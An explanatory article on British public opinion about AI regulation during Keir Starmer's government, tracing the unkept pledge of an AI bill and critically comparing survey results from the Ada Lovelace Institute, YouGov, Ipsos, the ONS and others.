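# British public opinion on AI regulation and Keir Starmer's pro-growth AI agenda

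## Starmer's AI policy and the delayed AI bill

Keir Starmer led the United Kingdom's Labour government from July 2024 to July 2026. His ministers treated artificial intelligence mainly as a source of economic growth and better public services, and they courted the companies that build it. Labour had also promised a law on the most powerful AI models. This became known in Westminster as the AI bill, but Starmer's government never introduced it. Surveys during this period repeatedly found that most people in Britain wanted AI regulated, and campaigners contrasted those findings with the lack of a bill. Labour's promise was narrower than the phrase "AI regulation" suggests, which affects whether the government was at odds with the public.

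### The promise of 2024

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the general election. The party pledged to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Computer Weekly. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes and to set up a Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help existing regulators update their rules and approve new products faster.

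The Conservative government of the day had no such law. Before the election, the law firm Pinsent Masons described a system in which regulators for each sector dealt with AI under their existing powers, guided by common principles. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, had voluntarily committed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test new models before release, and could withdraw without breaking the law.

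In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test results, as the law firm Bird & Bird recalled in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The European Union's AI Act is much broader, covering uses of AI across the economy.

The pledge was first tested on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech, which the government writes and the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament and present the government's planned laws. King Charles announced that ministers would seek to legislate to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Ministers did not specify the requirements, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the list of bills in the government's briefing notes did not include AI legislation.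 Euronews (2024) reported that many observers had expected a bill. Nine days after the speech, Kyle said, "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". More than a year later, a contributor to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) quoted those words in criticising the government.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

The government moved faster on AI growth than on the AI bill. Within days of taking office, Starmer asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to review how Britain could benefit from AI. On 13 January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the result, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and the government accepted every recommendation. The plan's three parts cover the foundations AI needs, AI adoption across the country, and support for British AI companies.

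In his launch speech, Starmer said the government would create "AI growth zones", beginning with sites such as Culham in Oxfordshire, and speed up planning permission and grid connections for data centres. It would also increase the public sector's computing power twentyfold. A National Data Library would give developers access to public data, and researchers would get safe access to NHS records. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, ministers added a council on AI's energy needs and a team to support "sovereign" AI, meaning capabilities that Britain controls. Starmer also announced £14 billion of private investment in data centres, including £12 billion from Vantage Data Centers.

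Starmer argued that countries were in a race to develop AI, and that some would export their breakthroughs while others would pay to import them. In Britain, he said, AI would speed up diagnoses and planning decisions, reduce paperwork for social workers, and tailor lessons to each child. He acknowledged experts' warnings about safety risks and promised that the technology would be safe. But he considered falling behind the bigger danger, and told public servants that they too often missed large opportunities for fear of small risks.

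How much growth AI would bring was uncertain. In December 2025, Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary that September, gave MPs two official estimates. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, estimated that AI could raise productivity by 0.2% over its forecast period. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add 1.5% a year. Kendall said she would gladly take even the lower figure and warned of "all sorts of claims going on".

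In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) said that Britain would be "pro-growth and pro-innovation" on regulation and would go its own way. In a line that critics and supporters have quoted since, he said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it". This, he said, would make regulation proportionate and scientifically grounded "when we do it". Taken literally, he was postponing the law for a stated reason rather than abandoning it, but he set no date and did not say what finding would show that the testing had gone far enough. In the same passage he told frontier companies that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world".

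### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute, which was responsible for the testing, would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Conservatives had founded the institute in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better matched the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

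The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treated this as a marked departure from the original mandate, while Kyle presented the new name as more accurate. Both accounts can be true, since the institute continued its weapons and cyber work but stopped covering some social harms.

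The renaming did not change the institute's legal position. AISI studies advanced models and tests them by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the planned AI bill would have required companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing.

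### One postponement after another

The *Computing* report, published soon after the renaming, also described the first clear delay. Ministers had originally intended to introduce the bill shortly after the 2024 election. Now they would not publish it before the summer of 2025, because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared a backlash from it. In January, Starmer had given a different reason, the need to understand the technology first. The two reasons are compatible, but the wish to align with Trump's administration had nothing to do with how much AISI had learned.

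The bill had still not appeared when Kendall took over in September, and the *PoliticsHome* contributor urged her to deliver it. On 17 November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that the government did not speculate about future sessions of Parliament, adding, "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

Kendall was more forthcoming before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2025. She opened the session by calling growth her "No. 1 priority". Near the end, after a discussion of AI assurance (independent checks that an AI system works as claimed), the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill first. Kendall said she was thinking of specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill", and Onwurah replied that this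 sounded like a no (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025).

Labour's manifesto had pledged a law covering a handful of AI companies. Kendall rejected a general AI law but did not say whether the narrower one would go ahead. Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, took her to mean that no overarching bill would come in the session due to start in mid-2026. That same week the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, released survey findings showing public support for an independent regulator.

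The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, ended the prospect of an AI bill during Starmer's time in office. The speech, published in the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), contained no AI bill and did not mention AI. The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which ministers presented as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained that the briefing notes for that bill did refer to AI. The bill would create powers to run "sandboxes", controlled settings in which businesses can try out new products in the real world. Figueiredo (2026) wrote in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that companies in a sandbox could test AI tools with fewer safeguards than usual. The government had promised new duties for developers of the most powerful AI models two years earlier, but was now planning to relax existing duties for firms trying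 out new products. Industry groups welcomed the sandbox plan but complained that it did not give them enough clarity, while others worried about the safeguards and about weaker scrutiny by Parliament.

### The rules that already applied

Existing law still applied to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 18 December 2025, junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan stated the government's position: "AI is already regulated in the UK." He pointed to data protection, competition and equality law and to sector-specific rules, and said the government would act where these proved insufficient. In January 2026 he added copyright to the list.

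In practice, the law regulates what people do with AI. An employer that uses software to sift job applicants must still obey equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office can act if the software misuses personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against illegal content and content harmful to children, including some generated by AI. But Kendall told the committee in December that her officials had found that the Act did not cover every AI chatbot, and she promised legislation if it was needed to fill the gap.

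British law has a larger gap at the development stage. Equality and data protection law can cover harmful uses of a frontier model, but neither requires the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities, or to share the results, before releasing it. Labour's pledge was meant to address this gap. Survey respondents who want AI regulated may therefore be asking for protections that partly exist already, or for rules on development, which British law hardly covers. A government would need to respond differently to each request.

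### Starmer's last months

Starmer gave his last major speech on AI as prime minister in June 2026. *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) set out three options for Britain: ignore AI, "remove the guardrails completely", or have government back British firms and spread the rewards. He announced a commitment to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips to boost promising start-ups, and reported that 1.7 million workers had received AI training, towards a target of 7.5 million by 2030.

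Starmer sounded more worried about the public than he had in January 2025. He said people needed to see benefits where they lived "for any of it to carry consent", and described meeting workers anxious about their jobs and parents anxious about their children. He threatened new law only on child safety. He called on technology companies to build controls into devices that would stop children sending or receiving sexually explicit images, and said he would legislate if they refused. The published text does not mention a law on frontier models.

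Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June (CBS News, *Who is Andy Burnham*, 2026), but his government kept to its position on AI legislation until he left office. When peers raised the subject again on 16 July, the minister's opening answer was about the Regulating for Growth Bill and the work of AISI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour leader the next day and became prime minister on 20 July (Lawless, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, 2026). Labour had still neither kept nor withdrawn its manifesto pledge on AI when he took office.

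### How a few thousand people can stand for a country

The surveys that critics set against this record covered at most a few thousand people out of nearly 70 million. A sample of that size can be enough if participants are selected at random. When every adult has a known probability of selection, the likely error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country: about three percentage points either way for 1,000 people, and about one and a half for 4,000. Organisers of probability panels try to meet this condition by drawing addresses or names at random and inviting those people to join. The better panels also find a way to include people who are not online. Many people decline, so the organisers still have to weight the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up themselves,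 often for small rewards. The polling company picks a sample with the right mix of age, sex, region and often education or past vote, and then weights the results. This is quicker and much cheaper, and it works well if panel members think like other people with the same characteristics. They may not do so on AI, because people who choose to answer questionnaires online may be more at ease with technology than others who match them on every characteristic the pollster checks. A larger sample would not correct this difference, and the usual margin of error does not measure it.

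## Surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have twice surveyed probability panels about AI. They ran the first survey in late 2022, under the Conservatives, and the second in November 2024, four months after Labour came to power and two months before Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Between the two, the share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. This question measured support for AI laws only indirectly, although some press reports took the result to mean that about seven in ten people wanted them.

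### The two waves

*How do people feel about AI?*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute in June 2023, reports the first wave of their survey. The researchers drew a random sample from a panel run by the research company Kantar, and 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales took part in November and December 2022. Of these, 252 took part by phone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began, so the results mostly describe opinion before the surge of interest in chatbots. Because many people find "AI" hard to define, the researchers gave everyone a definition and asked about 17 uses, from unlocking phones to autonomous weapons, with each person answering questions on nine of them.

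The second wave, conducted from 25 October to 24 November 2024, used a panel run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), a research charity. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members and 3,513 responded, or 62%. That rate doesn't count people who had declined to join the panel. The researchers included extra people on low incomes, people who rarely or never used the internet, and people from Black and Asian backgrounds, because an ordinary national sample contains too few people from each group to analyse separately. They then weighted the answers to correct for this.

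*How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report on this wave, acknowledged that the effort had limits. NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members, of whom 198 took part, so the margin of error for that group is about seven points either way. The researchers also thought they had probably still reached too few people with weak digital skills.

Respondents in both waves saw benefits in some uses of AI. In 2024, 91% thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial, and 86% thought the same of AI that assesses cancer risk from scans. Fewer saw benefits in AI that assesses eligibility for welfare (47%) or in driverless cars (45%). Starmer's promise of faster diagnoses therefore concerned a kind of AI that most people already considered beneficial. His plan to open public data to developers was riskier, because 83% of respondents in the same survey were concerned about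 public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI.

Half of respondents also said that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% said they did. Some 63% were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affected their lives.

### The question behind the 72%

In 2022, the researchers asked which of several measures, "if any, would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used". They asked essentially the same question in 2024, and both times people could choose as many measures as they liked. The most popular option was to have laws and regulations that ban some uses and set rules for "all AI technologies".

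The 2024 list had seven other measures:

- clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision (65%)
- specific information on how an AI system reached a decision about the respondent (61%)
- clear explanations of how AI systems work in general
- more human involvement in AI decisions
- assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable
- protection of personal information
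- regular checks that the AI did not discriminate

The 2022 list had seven measures in all, with a single item on explanations where the later list had two.

| | 2022 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Kantar | NatCen |
| Population | Adults in Great Britain | Adults in the United Kingdom |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Extra sampling of some groups | No | Yes |
| Measures on the list | 7 | 8 |
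| Chose laws and regulations | 62% | 72% |
| Chose appeal procedures | 59% | 65% |

Chance alone cannot explain the rise. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For 72% of 3,513 people this is 1.5 points, so the true figure was probably between 70.5% and 73.5%. The margin on the 2022 figure is also 1.5 points. The margin on the difference is therefore √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, which puts the rise at roughly 8 to 12 points. Weighting widens all these margins, but even if it halved the effective size of each sample, the margin on the rise would be about three points.

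That calculation covers only random sampling error, and the two waves also differed in other ways. Adding Northern Ireland could account for about one point of the rise at most, since it supplied 4% of the 2024 sample. The change of panel matters more, because Kantar and NatCen recruited different people, and NatCen's members may tick more boxes when they can choose several answers.

A general tendency to tick more boxes in 2024 might explain part of the ten-point rise for laws, but probably not all of it. Several items on the surveys' lists of possible benefits also drew more ticks that year. For example, the share who thought AI would reduce human error in assessing cancer risk rose from 53% to 64%, slightly more than the rise for laws. Other benefits showed no change, such as the 63% in both waves who thought driverless cars would help people who have difficulty driving.

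Other answers suggest that people had become more worried. In a separate question, people rated their concern about each use of AI on a scale instead of ticking boxes. Concern about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59%, while people's views of the benefits stayed broadly stable. The Ada Lovelace Institute said comparisons between the waves indicate trends but are "not conclusive evidence of changes over time". Demand for rules probably grew between 2022 and 2024, though by an uncertain amount.

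### Comfort and support for a law

Several organisations reported answers to a question about comfort as support for legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023) did this in its headline about the first wave. For the second wave, NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence AI* stated that 72% "support laws regulating AI use". The headline of UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) went further, although the article's first sentence described the finding correctly. The headline of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) kept to the wording of the question.

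Saying that laws would be reassuring is weaker than saying that Parliament should pass one. The researchers did not ask whether existing law was enough, and someone who wanted equality and data protection law properly enforced could have ticked the box. They also did not mention any drawbacks, such as slower access to new products. People answered after considering the possible benefits and harms of particular uses, so the harms were fresh in their minds.

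The question could also undercount people who favour strict rules. Someone who disliked AI so much that no law would reassure them had no reason to choose laws, even if they would have voted for a ban. Support for legislation could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

The option was also much broader than Labour's manifesto pledge on frontier AI. Laws to guide "all AI technologies" sound more like the "big all-encompassing Bill" that Kendall later rejected. Respondents were not asked whether the narrower AI bill would have satisfied them.

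### Who should be responsible for safety

The institutes also asked who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely". In 2022, people could choose up to two of seven options, and the most common choice was an independent regulator, at 41%. Among 18–24-year-olds, 43% chose the companies developing the technology, compared with 17% of people over 55.

In 2024, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies. People aged 18–44 still leaned towards the companies, and people over 55 towards the regulator. The regulator's 17-point rise does not show that support grew by that much, because respondents could probably choose more than two options this time, which raises the figures for most options. The shares for the regulator, the companies, international standards bodies and an oversight committee with citizen members add up to about 180%,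 before counting scientists and the other options.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous, since it can mean supervising AI or answering for what goes wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute suggested that younger people, who report more harm online, might be demanding more of developers. If so, choosing the companies does not mean wanting them to regulate themselves, and the tie in 2024 is less surprising.

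In the 2024 wave, the researchers also asked how important it was that the government or independent regulators, and not only private companies, should have four powers: to stop the use of harmful products, monitor risks, set safety standards, and obtain safety information from developers. They chose these powers because a future AI bill might include them. Some 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The power to obtain safety information resembles the code on sharing test results that Labour proposed before the election, although the question covered AI systems in general.

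### Left, right and attitudes to authority

Support for AI rules might matter less to a government if it came from only one side of politics. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined how views differ by political orientation in *Artificial intelligence: How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, a chapter of NatCen's annual *British Social Attitudes* report. They placed respondents to the 2024 survey on two scales, one from left to right and the other from "libertarian" to "authoritarian", which here means roughly from valuing personal freedom to valuing social order. They compared the third of respondents nearest each end of each scale.

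Earlier studies in the United States had found that conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it, so the researchers had reason to expect a divide in Britain. The British left and right did differ over particular uses of AI. The researchers scored each person's view from −3 to +3 by subtracting their level of concern from their view of the benefits. For AI in welfare assessments, the average was −0.6 on the left and +0.2 on the right. For facial recognition in policing, it was +0.7 among libertarians and +1.6 among authoritarians. People on the left worried more about job losses and discrimination, and 63% of them feared that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right.

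Differences on regulation were much smaller. Laws and regulations would reassure 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right. The gap was wider between libertarians (77%) and authoritarians (67%), although people who value freedom from the state might be expected to want fewer rules. Approval by a government regulator was less popular than laws but appealed to more than half of every group.

Small political differences remained after Sippy and colleagues adjusted for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. Income and digital skills appeared to matter more than politics. The odds of choosing laws were about 1.7 times as high among people with basic digital skills as among those without. The ratio was also about 1.7 for people with household incomes above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, compared with those below. These figures somewhat understate the political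 differences by comparison, because skills and income each had only two categories, while the political scales had several steps.

The income result also shows the weakness of the comfort question. People on lower incomes were less likely to choose laws, perhaps because they doubt that laws would protect them or that anything would make them comfortable. Their answers don't show that they are happier for AI to go unregulated, since they saw less benefit in most uses of AI once their concerns were subtracted.

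The press release for NatCen's chapter *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025) said that political values "strongly influenced" attitudes to AI, but the chapter itself was more cautious. Political views and personal characteristics together explained 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition and as little as 1% for mental health chatbots. At least on this measure, a Labour government would not have faced a large block of right-wing opinion opposed in principle to AI rules.

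### The polling of December 2025

A year after the second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned a poll on regulation alone. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results came out the day after Kendall ruled out a broad AI bill. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, set out the findings in an opinion article, *Great (public) expectations* (2025). The sample was 1,928 UK adults, interviewed in late 2025. Parker called it nationally representative but did not say whether it came from a probability or opt-in panel. She was arguing for regulation, so the exact wording of the questions is a better guide than her summary of them.

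The main finding was that 89% considered it important that AI "is regulated independently", while 1% considered it "not at all" important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". That is a more specific proposal than the one in Parker's account, which reports support for powers separately. For instance, 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful AI tools, 85% wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Most respondents therefore supported enforcement, but the 89% who wanted independent regulation were not necessarily endorsing a full design for a regulator.

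The poll also found that 84% were concerned about the government favouring the technology sector over the public when it regulates AI. CIR Magazine reported this as a fear that ministers would do so. People can be concerned about something without expecting it, so the figure does not show that 84% believed Starmer's government was siding with technology companies. Still, other answers suggest a good deal of suspicion, with 51% saying they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

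Some questions mentioned possible drawbacks of regulation. 89% of respondents agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are "proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds, even if they brought economic benefits. People often agree with survey statements, especially ones that sound responsible, and few would openly favour releasing unsafe products. But respondents did not agree with everything, and only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. This suggests limited public support for Starmer's argument that falling behind in the race was the bigger danger.

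Starmer's interest in "sovereign" AI met less opposition. Fewer than a quarter of respondents disagreed that the government should prioritise British AI companies, even if that meant going without more powerful foreign products.

### Why 58% and 89% can both be right

In 2024, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator as one of the bodies most responsible for AI safety. A year later, 89% called independent regulation important. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the difference between the questions could by itself account for most of the gap.

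Choosing from a list requires people to rank the options, whereas they can endorse a single proposal without passing over another. Someone who thinks the developer of an AI system should bear the main responsibility for its safety may leave the regulator unticked, yet still think independent regulation is important. A list also divides support between similar options. The 2022 list included the government, international standards bodies and an oversight committee with citizen members, all of which would provide some kind of outside oversight.

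Support also varied with the question in earlier surveys. In March 2023, the research company Public First asked 2,000 UK adults about a new government agency for AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute noted that 62% were in favour, compared with the 41% who had picked an independent regulator from a list in the institutes' own survey a few months before.

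| When | What people were asked to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2022 | Choose up to two bodies most responsible for AI safety | 41% chose an independent regulator |
| March 2023 | Say whether they supported a new government agency for AI models | 62% supported it |
| October–November 2024 | Choose the bodies most responsible, probably without the limit of two | 58% chose an independent regulator |
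| October–November 2024 | Rate the importance of government or regulators being able to stop harmful products | 88% called it important |
| Late 2025 | Rate the importance of independent regulation | 89% called it important |

The two results from 2024 are the most informative because the same people answered both questions in the same interview. The questions don't match exactly, since the one about powers covered government as well as regulators. But the 30-point gap within one survey shows that a similar gap between two surveys can appear without any change of opinion.

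The 89% suggests that very few people would object in principle if the government created a regulator. The 58% is better evidence of how many would want a regulator to be among those mainly in charge, and it is consistent with a law that also places heavy duties on the companies.

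## Polls by YouGov and others on AI risk, growth and limits

The surveys by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes covered AI in general. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, commissioned a YouGov poll about those systems. YouGov questioned 2,344 UK adults from its opt-in online panel on 16 and 17 January 2025, three days after Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Some questions concerned superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks.

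### ControlAI's proposed limits

According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 73% of respondents favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, 74% supported making AISI a regulator, and 71% supported a licensing regime. Support for other measures varied more:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI | 82% |
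| Legal accountability for companies whose AI causes harm | 82% |
| Monitoring of large clusters of AI chips | 76% |
| A ban on AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| A ban on AI that could repeatedly improve itself | 63% |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

Perrigo (2025) reported the findings three weeks later in the TIME article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. The dates, sample size and percentages match ControlAI's, so both accounts describe the same poll. Perrigo was more specific about the 87%, who backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

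These questions matched Labour's planned AI bill more closely than the two institutes' questions had. For example, 82% wanted testing by AISI to be compulsory, as the bill would have made it. Support was lowest for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, which would have gone far beyond anything Labour had promised. The lower support suggests that respondents were not simply agreeing to everything.

ControlAI's summary gives the results without the questions, which makes some of them hard to interpret. For instance, 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence, but only 60% would ban smarter-than-human AI. Some people may want development to go slowly without wanting to outlaw it. ControlAI also says that respondents preferred "a government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential dangers" to "the current unregulated approach". If they saw those phrases, the question was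 biased towards the framework, and it was also misleading because AI was already subject to some regulation.

### Is AI good for the economy?

Starmer's case for AI rested largely on growth. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, also wanted Britain to adopt AI faster. It commissioned Ipsos to survey 3,727 people aged 16 and over between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Ipsos used a probability panel, so its sample represents the country better than YouGov's.

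*What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reported that 39% of respondents saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The Guardian article *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank* (Milmo, 2025) put the share who saw a risk at 38%, a difference that rounding could explain. Roughly two-fifths chose neither answer.

This result is a more direct problem for Starmer's agenda than most findings on regulation. Someone who wants stronger rules may still think AI will make the country richer, but many people in this survey doubted it would. They were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. Among 45–54-year-olds, 29% saw AI mainly as a risk to them personally and 27% mainly as an opportunity.

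Only 34% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about AI. Many of the people YouGov had asked about self-improving AI or clusters of chips five months earlier were therefore probably new to those ideas. Their answers are better evidence of a general wish for caution than of support for a particular measure.

As part of his growth agenda, Starmer had promised to speed up planning permission for data centres. In November 2026, after he had left office, Ipsos and BBC Woman's Hour asked people about having one nearby. Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) linked the opposition to worries about energy bills and the environment. People often object to large developments near their homes, so this is weak evidence of what they think about AI itself.

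### Safety or opportunity in the Compass

*UK Compass*, a study of British attitudes to AI, used six forced-choice questions, which made respondents pick between two aims instead of endorsing both. The research organisation Diffusion.Au and its partner CPS Insights ran the survey in December 2025, and YouGov collected the answers from 2,911 UK adults. The sample included extra Black British and South-East Asian respondents, and extra voters from marginal constituencies.

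Between three and seven times as many people chose the protective option as the alternative on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright and child safety. Respondents were close to evenly split on digital ID and access to NHS data. Diffusion.Au describes the six questions as choices between safety and economic opportunity, but its claim that the public "pick safety every time" overstates these results.

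The survey's best-known result also came from a choice between two positions. Some 85% said the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. As Diffusion.Au presents it, this choice is lopsided because the first option states a goal that almost everyone shares, while the second offers no benefit, not even the economic opportunity it was supposed to represent. A more balanced version might have asked people to choose between stronger laws that could delay new products and lighter rules that could fail to prevent some harms.

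The poll's options also left out the government's policy, a mixture of existing law and voluntary testing. The 85% is good evidence that few people want to leave AI safety to the companies, but it does not show how many would choose a new law over the system Britain had.

The near-even split on NHS data suggests how much a concrete benefit can matter. Diffusion.Au says the question was about sharing patient data with technology companies to improve services, and the two sides were only seven points apart. The subject differs as well as the wording, so the comparison is not a clean test, but a survey published in June 2024 points the same way. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) presented UK adults with a trade-off that had a drawback on each side: prioritising responsible development, even if countries like China took the lead, or staying at the frontier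 of AI. Public First, the research company behind the survey, reported that the public disagreed on which should come first.

Diffusion.Au's 85% does not form a trend with the earlier 62%, 72% and 89% from the Ada Lovelace Institute's work, because only the 62% and 72% come from the same question, and 85% is lower than 89%. Diffusion.Au nevertheless defended its figure as the latest point on a line "climbing consistently for years". Its executive director, Daniel Stone, was more careful when he called the study "a snapshot of a fast-moving moment, not a verdict".

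### Jobs and the price of regulation

The polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over about AI and work for King's College London between 16 and 22 April 2026, along with separate samples of students, young people and employers. The university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 66% thought AI companies should be closely regulated even if this slowed development.

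The 66% who wanted AI "closely regulated" is well below the 89% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll who wanted AI products proved safe before release. Both questions mentioned a delay, but people who want products "proved to be safe" may have doubts about close regulation as the method. The 66% figure is probably the better guide to how many people would accept regulation once they had been told of a drawback.

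King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked people which statement was closest to their view. 57% chose "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", 17% chose the alternative, that AI would create as many jobs as it eliminated or more, and 26% said they did not know. Both statements included a reason, but neither covered a modest net loss of jobs. People who expected one had to choose between mass unemployment, no loss at all and "don't know", so the 57% may include some whose fears were milder than the statement. Workers were calmer about their own jobs, with 55% not worried that AI would replace them and 38% worried.

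Opinium found that 53% supported taxing companies that replaced workers with AI and using the money for retraining. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 47% supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Opinium's figure may be higher because its respondents knew what the tax would pay for.

### More use and more worry

In one of its own AI polls, YouGov questioned 1,287 UK adults online on 4 December 2025, the day after Kendall ruled out a broad AI bill. It found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were "very" concerned and 45% "somewhat". The question set no time limit, so a person who thinks a disaster is possible in a century could reasonably have said they were concerned. In the same research, 34% said they used AI frequently and another 25% occasionally.

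Both worry about AI and use of it seem to have grown since. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, in a week of prominent warnings about the technology. The next month, its *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half the public used AI every week, despite concerns about privacy and trust.

Official figures show a longer shift in opinion than the few weeks of worry that news coverage can cause. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), which has no stake in the argument about AI rules, surveyed 3,510 adults in Great Britain in June 2026. It drew them at random from people who had taken part in its earlier surveys. It found that 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 43% saw equal risks and benefits and 13% saw more benefits. The ONS gave respondents a definition of AI and changed it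 slightly between the two surveys, though hardly enough to explain a rise of 13 points.

In the Blair Institute's survey, 26% of weekly AI users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who did not use it. Gilbert and Zandermann described a spiral in which people who trust AI use it more, and people who use it come to trust it more. The first effect alone could explain the whole difference. If use strongly increased trust, worry should have fallen as AI spread, but it rose.

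### Different sponsors, similar distrust

Polling companies choose the sample and weight the answers, but the client usually chooses the topic. ControlAI asked about limits on AI, while the Blair Institute asked what was stopping people from using it, framing low use as the problem. Both still found distrust, as did organisations with less of a stake in the outcome.

| Commissioned by | Fieldwork | Dates | Sample | A result on trust |
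|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | YouGov | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 | 9% trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation |
| Tony Blair Institute | Ipsos | 30 May–4 June 2025 | 3,727 | 38% named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using it |
| Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights | YouGov | December 2025 | 2,911 | 18% had some trust in the government's ability to control AI |
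| YouGov | YouGov | 4 and 8 December 2025 | 1,287 and 1,187 | 60% had little or no trust in AI to make decisions or take actions |
| King's College London | Opinium | 16–22 April 2026 | 2,000 | 65% expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies |

This distrust has different targets. A more accurate chatbot might satisfy people who doubt its answers, but it would not reassure those who doubt the motives of the company that makes it. Dislike of the companies was still common in autumn 2026, when *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

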